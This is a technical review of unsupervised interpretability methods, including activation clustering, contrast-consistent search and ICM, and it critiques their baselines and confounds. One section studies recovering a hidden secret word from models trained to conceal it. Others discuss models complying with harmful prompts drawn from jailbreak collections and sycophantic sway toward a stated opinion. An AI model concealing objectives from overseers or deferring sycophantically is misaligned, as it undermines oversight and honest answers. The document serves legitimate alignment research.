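Researchers were clustering activations long before large language models existed. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The network received each of the 29 vocabulary words as a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so nothing in the input marked "cat" as more similar to "mouse" than to "chase". After training, Elman averaged the activations of 150 internal units over all occurrences of each word and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, then split the verbs by whether they take a direct object and the nouns by whether they are animate.

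In a footnote, Elman passes on a warning from Tony Plate that averaging could produce such clusters even in an untrained network. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average activations would be similar.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on sentences from Elman's grammar and repeated the clustering without the network. They measured how often each word in the text was followed by each of the others, and clustered the words by these probabilities. The clusters were very similar to those from the network's averaged activations. Chater and Conkey concluded that the network had learned the statistics of the text. But the clusters alone could not show that it had learned anything more than word order. Their comparison is an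 early *text-only baseline*, in which a researcher applies the same analysis to a simple description of the text and checks how much of the result also appears without the network.

In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. For each language model they tested, they averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence and clustered the averages with a Gaussian mixture, which is similar to k-means but lets a point belong partly to several clusters. They then labelled each cluster with its most common source and measured *purity*, the share of sentences whose source matched their cluster's label. They also included several baselines.

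With five clusters, Google's model BERT-base reached a purity of 87.7%. A baseline that averaged word2vec vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, reached 53.7%. With fifteen clusters the gap narrowed to 88.4% against 73.4%. So a large part of the division by source was available from the words alone, and the model's use of context added to it. (Purity cannot fall below 20% with five equally large sources, so the 15% that the paper reports for random assignment must come from a different calculation.)

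The misplaced sentences show what the clusters captured besides source. The software manuals cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitles cluster included 372 sentences from other sources, and 61% of these contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. One was "What is Avonex?", from a medical document. Some misplaced sentences fit their cluster better than their source label, such as a line of dialogue about a high priest in the Koran cluster.

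### Recursive k-means on a modern model

In September 2026 a researcher posted a much larger study of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It used nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, one for every token except the first in each of 50,000 documents of general text. The author centred the activations, scaled them to length 1 and ran k-means with 64 clusters on a sample of one million. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two with k-means then produced a tree with 2,048 clusters at its lowest level.

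The author read examples from the clusters and named what they had in common. The first level had clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster divided into physical things and abstract or social ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits had no clear meaning. For example, the first division of the verb cluster put "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. At the finest level, several clusters contained only the word "in": one after verbs, one in medical text and one at the start of sentences.

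The named clusters are lexical, grammatical and topical groups, and none corresponds to a safety-relevant concept. This is weak evidence about whether the model represents such concepts, because the study clustered single-token activations from general documents. Harmful intent is rare in such documents, and the identity of the current word probably accounts for much of the variation in single-token activations.

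A decoy test measured the clusters' coherence without relying on one person's reading. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash received two sets of twenty snippets, each snippet with one token highlighted. One set contained the twenty best-matching examples from a single cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of twenty different clusters. Gemini had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials, it was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for latents of an SAE with 65,536 entries.

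The author suggests that this comparison may be unfair to the SAE because each latent had far fewer candidate snippets than each cluster. The 64 first-level clusters had about 161,000 candidates each, so the top twenty were the best 0.01%. For the SAE, dividing 2.55 million activations by 65,536 latents gives about 39 candidates each, so the top twenty would be half of them and would include many weak matches. But this estimate counts only one latent per activation, and an SAE normally has several active at once. The average latent therefore had more than 39 candidates, so the difference in candidates may explain less of the gap than it appears to.

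Even the 97% score covers only the few examples closest to each centroid, and the rest of a cluster with 161,000 members could be much more mixed. A cluster can also pass the test on spelling alone. If all twenty highlighted tokens in one set are "in" and the other set has twenty different words, the judge can choose correctly without understanding the text. Grouping tokens by spelling, without a neural network, would probably score close to 100%. The test shows that a reader can see a pattern in a cluster's most central examples, but not whether that pattern is more than a repeated word.

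The author also replaced single activations with a cluster's centroid and let the model continue writing. In one example, the centroid of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops made the model begin a new sentence in the middle of the old one. This is evidence that the model uses what the centroid contains. But the replacement changes the activation's whole direction, so it cannot show which property shared by the cluster's members caused the effect.

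### How Exemplar Partitioning works

The method by Rumbelow from the earlier colour-word examples is called Exemplar Partitioning. It begins with a calibration sample of activations, which sets a centre μ and a distance threshold. It maps every activation a to

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

and measures distance by the cosine of the angle between the results. The researcher chooses a percentile p, and the threshold is the distance that p per cent of pairs in the sample fall below. With p = 10, two activations count as close if they are nearer to each other than about 90% of pairs.

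The algorithm then goes through the data once, adding activations to regions or starting new ones as in the colour-word experiment. The activation that starts a region is its *exemplar*. The exemplar stays fixed, and the algorithm compares later activations with it. When Rumbelow used a running average instead, the averages drifted towards the centre of the data and a few very large regions ended up containing most of the activations. Construction stops when a full batch (16,384 activations in the main dictionaries) produces no new region.

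The number of regions depends on the data and the threshold. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, general text gave 203 regions with p = 10 and 20,295 with p = 1. At layer 20 and a fixed threshold, chat transcripts gave 89 regions, mathematics 54 and computer code 42. The method also needs relatively little data. One dictionary needed 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than Google used to train a comparable SAE for the same model family.

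Its main weakness is that the first activation to arrive in an area becomes the exemplar, so the regions depend on the order of the data. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders, paired up their regions, and measured the cosine similarity between the average activations of each pair. The similarity was higher for regions with many members that point in similar directions. A score that combines the two properties is

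D = log₁₀(n c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. A region with 1,000 members and c = 0.5 has D ≈ 2.4. The fifth of regions with the highest D had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 across orders, and the lowest fifth 0.59 to 0.62. Researchers can therefore set the least stable regions aside after a single build. Stability is not evidence of meaning, however, since a region for one common word may well recur in every build.

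The regions rarely coincide with SAE latents. Rumbelow compared the top-scoring tokens for each region with those for each of about 16,000 latents. At best, about one region in five had a strong match. Even the dictionary with 20,295 regions matched only 6.7% of the latents. Neither figure shows which method is closer to the features the network uses.

### Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions

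The separation of harmful from harmless prompts, described earlier, is the result most directly relevant to safety. At the best layers of the tuned models, 99% to 100% of harmful prompts were in regions that contained no harmless prompts. In the original models, the share was far lower and varied by layer, falling as low as 2% in Gemma.

The wholly harmful regions are too large for chance to explain their purity. Gemma's 37 held 31.5 prompts each on average, and Llama's 91 held 12.9. If half of all prompts are harmful, the chance that 13 random ones all are is about 1 in 8,000. The number of regions also does not explain the effect of tuning. Original Llama had a share of 38% at a layer with 59 regions, while tuned Llama had a share of 87% at a different layer with 65.

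A more serious concern is that the regions may reflect differences between the collections that supplied the prompts. The harmful prompts came from five collections that researchers use to attack or test models: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. The harmless ones all came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using four of the same five harmful collections. When the harmless prompts came from a collection called Dolly, the probes were at least 99% accurate on the original prompts but only 18% to 37% accurate on cleaned versions of them. The study concludes that the probes had learned the format of the instructions and certain trigger words. The probes were trained with labels, so the result does not carry over directly to clusters, but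 it shows that activations on these collections contain strong cues to harmfulness other than the meaning of the request.

Rumbelow addresses the problem with a text-only baseline. It represents each prompt by its words and pairs of adjacent words, weighting more heavily those that are rare in the rest of the data (TF-IDF), and then applies k-means with 161 clusters, the number of regions in tuned Llama. Only 27% of harmful prompts fell in wholly harmful clusters. Shared vocabulary is therefore not enough to produce the 99% to 100%, at least with this method of clustering.

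A word-count baseline misses similarities in subject and style. "Describe how to forge a prescription" and "Explain the steps for faking a doctor's note" share both, but have almost no words in common. A model that grouped prompts by the subject of crime would beat the baseline without representing harmful intent. Harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a question about how pharmacists detect forgeries, would help separate intent from subject, but the Alpaca prompts were not chosen to include them.

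The original models are a stronger control than the word count because they processed the same prompts and could already represent subject and style. However, Rumbelow presented all prompts in a chat format and used only the final token, which the original models had not been trained to treat as the point where a reply begins. They may have represented the distinction at earlier tokens without carrying it forward to the final one.

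The regions reflect more than whether the model will refuse. Of the 78 harmful prompts that tuned Llama complied with, 75 were in wholly harmful regions, as were 32 of the 34 that Gemma complied with. Rumbelow takes this as a sign that the models recognised these prompts as harmful but failed to refuse at a later stage. The numbers would be the same if the regions tracked which collection each prompt came from. However, intervening on the regions changed whether the models refused, which is evidence that the models use something the regions capture.

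Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts raises the variance due to harmfulness and also makes pure regions easier to obtain. If one harmless prompt in 500 fell in a harmful region, that would be two or three of the 1,176 harmless prompts here, but about 2,000 in a million prompts from ordinary users. If only 100 of that million were harmful, the "harmful" regions would contain mostly harmless prompts. The 99% to 100% figures measure how well the regions separate this collection, not how pure they would be in ordinary traffic.

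### A search for a hidden word

Rumbelow's other safety-related test used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about one secret word without saying it. For each version, Rumbelow took 500 transcripts of the guessing game and clustered the activations at two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. Rumbelow then ran the same transcripts through the original model. Regions that contained activations only from the trained version became candidates for the secret.

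Rumbelow interpreted each candidate region by ranking the model's whole vocabulary by how closely each token's vector matched the region's average. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one candidate region had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". For the remaining two, "rock" and "salt", no candidate region contained a recognisable clue at any layer tested.

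The original model is a control for the text because both models processed the same transcripts. A region that only the trained model's activations reach must therefore reflect something that training added. One of the transcripts for "gold" did contain the word, but removing it did not affect the result.

The 19 of 21 measures recovery, since Rumbelow knew the secret word when choosing the best region for each model. Someone who did not know the word would need a rule for choosing. Under one such rule, which uses only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version, the secret was among their top four tokens in 13 of 21 models. In a separate test, another model tried to guess the secret using the top-ranked region's tokens. The tokens improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon", but made them worse for "chair", where the region decoded to "Sure" and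 "OK", and for "flag", where the model often guessed "banner".

The secret was also unusually prominent, because training had concentrated on one word and the activations were taken when the model was about to give a hint about it. In 13 of the models, the region that revealed the secret held between 240 and 335 activations. A hidden objective that affected only a few replies would be much less prominent, and nobody would know which tokens to examine.

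### What a concept benchmark measures

Tests of this kind cover one concept at a time. AxBench, the benchmark of 500 named concepts described earlier, covers many more. These are some of the results that Rumbelow reports for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, averaged over all the concepts:

| Method | Use of labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | selects a region | 0.937 |
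| Bag of words | fits a weight for each word | 0.931 |
| SAE, best of about 16,000 latents | selects a latent | 0.911 |
| SAE, latent paired with the concept | none for selection | 0.755 |

The regions score within 0.009 of the probe, although the algorithm built them without labels. Rumbelow tested five dictionary sizes, each with two ways of representing a region, and 0.937 is the best of the ten scores. Regions represented by their average beat the best SAE latent at four of the five sizes, but regions represented by their exemplar did so at only one.

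The bag-of-words classifier uses no activations and only counts which words a text contains, yet it scores higher than the SAE and only 0.006 lower than the regions. Most of these concepts must therefore be detectable from vocabulary, which is unsurprising for concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". The bag of words has an advantage because it fits its weights to labelled texts, while the other two methods only select an entry. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method finds anything beyond wording and topic.

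A high score does not require a separate entry for each concept. A dictionary with only 226 regions still reached 0.889 on 500 concepts, so each region had to cover more than two concepts on average. A region for computer code could probably detect debugging, error messages and version numbers fairly well if the texts without those concepts are about cooking or football.

The two SAE rows differ only in how the latent was chosen. The benchmark's concept names come from machine-written descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept is paired with the latent it was written to describe. That latent scores 0.755 on average, and the latent selected as best using labelled examples scores 0.911. Either many descriptions are inaccurate, or many latents respond to only some of the texts that fit their description. In both cases, a person who searches a dictionary by its descriptions will often choose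 a worse detector than the best one it contains.

The benchmark is also limited as a test of discovery, because all 500 concepts are ones that an SAE had already produced and a language model could put into words. It cannot include concepts that SAEs systematically miss.

In Rumbelow's other benchmark, classifiers learned to predict properties such as profession, sentiment, news topic and programming language from how often a text's tokens fell into each region. They reached 90.5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full activations with 20,295 regions, and 82% with 203. The regions preserve a good deal of information about what a text is about, but the tasks did not include intent or honesty.

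### Mathematical reasoning as a counter-example

Unlike the studies so far, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, report clusters that follow the approach to a problem rather than its topic. They gave 3,800 problems from five mathematical data sets to eight open models and recorded each model's activations as it wrote its solutions. They then clustered the solutions separately for each model and data set, which made 40 clusterings with 225 clusters in total.

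A cluster counted as *topic-pure* if more than 70% of its problems had the same topic label, such as algebra or geometry. Only 36.9% of the clusters built from internal measurements were topic-pure, compared with 81.8% for a text-only baseline that applied TF-IDF to the text of the same solutions and otherwise used the same procedure.

Both percentages include GSM8K, a data set of school word problems whose clusters are all topic-pure because it has only one topic label. Without GSM8K, the figure for internal measurements falls to 22%. The figure for text would fall to about 77%, assuming the text clustering had the same number of GSM8K clusters, so the contrast remains. In the two collections of competition problems, only one of 86 internal clusters was topic-pure.

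For each component of the network, Goudarzi and colleagues computed two versions of the average size of its activations over the solution, and multiplied one of them by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to that component's weights. These internal measurements record how strongly each component responded but, unlike the activations in the other studies, they omit direction. Researchers usually model features as directions, so the study does not show how the activations themselves would cluster.

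Goudarzi and colleagues propose that the clusters correspond to *approaches*, meaning reusable solution patterns. In one cluster, the five most central problems came from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and the model solved all of them by writing the conditions as equations and eliminating variables. Three tests of unequal strength support this interpretation.

The first test compares each clustering with 200 random divisions of the same solutions into groups of the same sizes. Each of the 40 clusterings had tighter and better separated groups than all 200 of its random divisions. K-means would pass this test on almost any data because, unlike a random division, it optimizes for tight groups.

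For the second test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five most central solutions of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed the same specific approach, and that approach was more than a restatement of the topic. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the real clusters. They passed only 6% and 11% of control sets, which contained five random solutions from other clusters of the same data set, so they did not find a shared approach in just any five solutions.

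The judges recognised the approaches by reading the solutions, so the approaches are visible in the text. The solutions in a text-based cluster might therefore share an approach as well as a topic. Goudarzi and colleagues do not report whether judges found shared approaches in those clusters. The results show that internal clusters follow topic less closely than text-based clusters do, but not that they follow approach more closely.

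The third test is the strongest because it changes the approach directly. It used 50 problems, two paraphrases of each, and prompts that asked for different solution methods. In all eight models, the requested methods led to at least two different clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems. In seven models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original wording. In the eighth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 48% did.

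One of these percentages is a share of problems and the other is a share of paraphrases. For the smallest Qwen model, 28 of the 100 paraphrases moved to another cluster. Depending on how they were distributed, this affected between 28% and 56% of the problems, compared with 64% for changes of method. The gap is wider for the 7B Qwen model, at 16% to 32% against 64%. The method seems to matter more than the wording of the question, though by a smaller margin in some models than the original figures suggest. Changing the method also changes the text, for example by adding equations or lengthening a list of cases, and the clusters could reflect those differences.

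The study is still good evidence that unsupervised clusters can capture more than topics. Its clusters may have done so partly because the researchers clustered each data set separately, so differences in format between school problems and competition problems could not dominate the result.

### How much a text-only baseline can settle

A model computes its activations from the text, so any cluster of activations in principle also divides the texts. A text-only baseline can therefore test only whether a simple procedure could have found the same division without the network, not whether a property is absent from the text. When a simple procedure could have found it, as with Elman's word classes and most AxBench concepts, the clusters are not evidence that the network has a more abstract representation, though it may have one.

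A baseline that does worse is harder to interpret, because it may be a poor description of the text. Word counts, for example, ignore word order and treat synonyms as unrelated. A more demanding baseline would cluster the output of a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Other useful comparisons are the model before tuning and a network of the same design with random weights. The random network would also address Plate's objection to Elman's averages. Each baseline should have the same number of clusters and the same access to labels as the method under test, since a difference in either may affect the scores.

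No baseline can separate properties that always occur together, and in Rumbelow's data "harmful" and "from an attack collection" apply to exactly the same prompts. Separating the two requires harmful and harmless requests from the same source, on the same subjects and in similar wording.

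## Experiments that set truth against a stronger feature

Researchers can also separate two properties by adding one of them to examples at random, so that it is unrelated to the target concept, and then checking which of the two the method finds. Most of these experiments use truth as the target because they began as tests of one method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

### Contrast-consistent search

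*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS to find what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. CCS learns a single direction rather than clusters or a dictionary, but researchers have also run k-means and PCA on the same activations, with similar results.

CCS turns each yes/no question into a *contrast pair*, which is the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One text is true and the other is false, and they are otherwise almost identical. It records the activation at the last token of each text, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

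The texts also differ in an obvious surface feature, their final word. To remove this difference, CCS normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each h⁺ and the average "No" activation from each h⁻. If half of the questions have the answer yes, each group contains as many true texts as false ones, so the subtraction preserves the difference between true and false.

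A probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

p = σ(θ · h + b)

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training uses no labels. It chooses θ and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5. The second term prevents this by pushing the lower of the two probabilities towards 0. The total is zero only when one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

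The loss does not determine whether a high value means true or false. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, a choice that uses a very small amount of label information.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly (*zero-shot*), which the paper reports as a 4% improvement. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten data sets. Including T0 would shrink the lead to 1.2 points. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

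CCS was appealing because it might work when a model's output could not be trusted. In one test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The zero-shot accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the added text may have lowered its accuracy because it was unusual rather than because it was false.

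One result from Burns and colleagues suggests that CCS gets most of its accuracy from the contrast pairs, although they argued that it works because truth has a logical structure that few other features share. They subtracted one normalised activation in each pair from the other, took the first principal component of the differences, and classified each question by the sign of its difference's projection onto that component. This method ignores the logical structure and still reached 70.1% accuracy. The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts have in common and leaves truth as one of the few large differences.

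### The loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach as low a CCS loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions as by tracking truth. Their first theorem shows that the loss is zero if the probe outputs the property's value (1 or 0) for the "Yes" text and one minus that value for the "No" text.

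This table uses four questions to show why. One probe tracks the correct answer, and the other tracks whether the question mentions an animal. Each cell gives the probe's probabilities for the "Yes" text and the "No" text.

| Question | Truth probe | Animal probe | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Do penguins fly? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is ice frozen water? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
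| Is the Moon a star? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

For the penguins, the animal probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. The consistency term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0, although the answer is wrong. The animal probe gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than guessing. The loss is zero whenever one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0, regardless of which gets which. All 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign these values to the four pairs therefore have zero loss.

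Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probabilities in between. Any probe can be changed to follow any yes/no property without changing its loss. The change replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe and the property disagree about a question. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

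This theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term, which Farquhar and colleagues change to min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². In the example, the corrected term is 0.01 both before and after. The original term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training finds them. CCS trains a linear probe on the activations, so it cannot track a property that no direction separates. It could still find truth in practice if truth were the most prominent difference within the pairs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, link the CCS loss to variance, so CCS tends to favour the same dominant directions as PCA.

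### Random words and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested the methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews from IMDb. Each text contained a review followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. In the modified version, they added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. They ran CCS, PCA and two-cluster k-means from 50 random starting points each.

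All three methods predicted sentiment well from the original texts. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means divided the pairs by the added word instead. The results for CCS depended on the starting point, and in many runs it predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still predicted sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

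The next experiment used a more natural feature than the word "Banana" at the end of a film review. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have found something simpler than the model's representation of what Alice believes. Only one text in each pair ends by repeating the word that Alice used, so a direction that detects the repetition would give exactly the same predictions.

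In a further experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a passage from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries, and half of the passages were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer for company passages while staying accurate on the rest. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of passage.

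The effect also varied between models and data sets. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, less than they affected Chinchilla, and the methods picked up Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, the correct choice remained more prominent than Banana or Shed, so PCA and k-means still found it. With T5-11B, the untuned version of the Google model, every unsupervised method scored around chance on DBpedia, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task.

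Because the words were random, these experiments are clear evidence that an unsupervised method can miss a target that the activations contain and find a stronger feature instead, but they don't show how often this would happen with natural data. Splitting the prompts equally between two words gives the added feature the largest variance possible for its strength. The Banana and Shed prompts also ended with the added word, so the activations were recorded at that word. A competing feature in real data could be rarer or occur far from the recorded token, but real data may also contain many competing features at once, and nobody will have a list of them.

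Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own, so further consistency tests would not distinguish the model's beliefs from the others.

### Normalising within clusters

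Laurito and colleagues explain how a word that appears in both texts of a pair can still affect the difference between their activations, even though subtracting one from the other should cancel it. If the model represents the combination of "positive" and "Banana" as well as each word separately, the change from "positive" to "negative" is different with "Banana" than with "Shed". The difference within each pair then depends partly on the added word.

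The four points (±3, ±1) from the earlier example can represent these differences after ordinary normalisation. The first coordinate is 3 for Banana and −3 for Shed, and the second is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The top principal component lies along the first coordinate. But if we first subtract the Banana average from the Banana pairs and the Shed average from the Shed pairs, all the points move to (0, ±1) and differ only in sentiment.

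Cluster-Norm, the method that Laurito and colleagues propose, does this without being told which word each pair contains. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, and cluster the averages.
2. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster.
3. Run CCS or PCA on the result.

Each pair contains one true text and one false one, so its average should be the same along the truth direction whichever text is true. Clustering these averages can therefore group the pairs by the added word but not by truth, the feature being sought. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, does not need the number of clusters in advance.

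These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on film reviews with an added feature. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained with labels.

| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
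| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Cluster-Norm undid most of the damage from random words. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but did almost nothing for PCA. Results for five other models were mostly similar, although Cluster-Norm made the probes worse for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in the experiment with Alice.

The method relies on the added feature being roughly independent of the target. If every Banana review were positive and every Shed review negative, subtracting each cluster's average would remove the sentiment together with the word. Assigning the words at random prevents this in the experiments, but it can still happen in natural data.

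Cluster-Norm also did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. Farquhar and colleagues found that an instruction to interpret questions literally and ignore common myths changed the accuracy of the unsupervised methods. Laurito and colleagues saw the same effect on a set of true and false claims, where the instruction raised the accuracy of PCA from 0.66 to 0.79 with either normalisation. Every text in a run has the same instruction, so the instruction creates no clusters for the method to separate. Laurito and colleagues conclude that Cluster-Norm removes distractions but does not distinguish what a model knows from what a character in the prompt would know.

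Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice's dislike of companies was only implied. In Mistral-7B, her example lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers on company passages from 0.96 to 0.39, but PCA on the activations still scored 1.00, and CCS was accurate in most runs. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this result, in which the correct answer can be recovered from a model whose output is wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B, a tenth the size of Chinchilla, represents Alice's opinion less prominently.

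### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, later introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which replaces the logical structure of truth with mutual predictability: it searches for a set of labels that a model can easily predict from one another. ICM uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, but it raises the same question of which concept an unsupervised search will find.

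Suppose each example xᵢ is a claim and its label yᵢ is "True" or "False". ICM gives a set of labels the score

U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

P is the probability that the model assigns to a label after reading the other examples with their labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked "True". α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search could reach a high score by giving every example the same label, which almost always happened on one of the data sets.

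The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

ICM came close to the accuracy of training with correct labels. It reached 77.0% on solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for correct labels, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. For judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which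 scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

They then designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

This failure is unusual because the missed target was a surface feature, a single word. Labels based on that word would also be easy to predict from one another, since a model given a hundred examples could probably work out the rule. More than one concept can therefore score highly. The search most likely settled on the model's own idea of a good poem, because the question suggested it. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model. No method without labels could have identified the preference for that word, so the test provides little evidence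 about concepts that a model does associate with the question.

### Cues added to mathematics problems

Most of these methods had done well on data sets in which no strong feature competed with truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them on data that does have such a feature. Instead of ICM, they ran a method that uses less compute and had given similarly accurate labels in earlier work. This method prompts the model to label examples, puts those labels into the next prompt, and repeats.

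They also tested probes trained on an easy task, using labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would also work on harder questions. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been tuned as assistants.

The first data set paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same school mathematics problem, and the task was to say which was more correct. In each experiment, Canavan and colleagues added one of three cues, always favouring one of the two solutions at random:

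- *Sycophancy*: the prompt said that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions.
- *Punctuation*: one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- *Tense*: one solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Although the three planted features were equally frequent, only the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed it by no more than 5 points for most methods, and tense by no more than 2.

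Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than the other two cues. They inferred this from the drop in accuracy and did not measure salience separately, so salience does not yet independently explain the drop. A professor's answer is also normally good evidence about the correct answer, whereas exclamation marks are not, so a model can reasonably take it into account. The cue may therefore lower accuracy because it is relevant to the question, not only because it is strong.

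Cluster-Norm did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA on these problems, possibly because the professor names a different number each time. Alice always used one of two words, which could easily produce two clusters. But grouping pairs by which solution the professor supports would require a feature that compares his number with both solutions.

### Competing features in natural text

Two other data sets contain competing features that nobody planted, so they are more relevant to natural data. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues asked about stance in one version of the prompt and about correctness in the other.

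Every method's predictions agreed more with stance than with correctness when the prompt asked about stance, and nearly every method's still did when it asked about correctness. Some of this may be because the model didn't know the facts, since a model with 8 billion parameters cannot be expected to know whether a politician's figure for a state budget is right. If a model represents truth only weakly, even a moderately strong competing feature will dominate it.

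The other data set, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites. With one exception, the methods' predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the sexual explicitness labels, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Judging sexual explicitness takes no specialist knowledge, so ignorance is a less likely explanation here.

These results show that natural text can lead the methods to a feature other than truth, even when no researcher has added one. They do not show how often this happens, because Canavan and colleagues chose subjects on which language models were already known to have biases. In the original CCS experiments, the ten data sets were also natural, and the first principal component often followed the correct answer.

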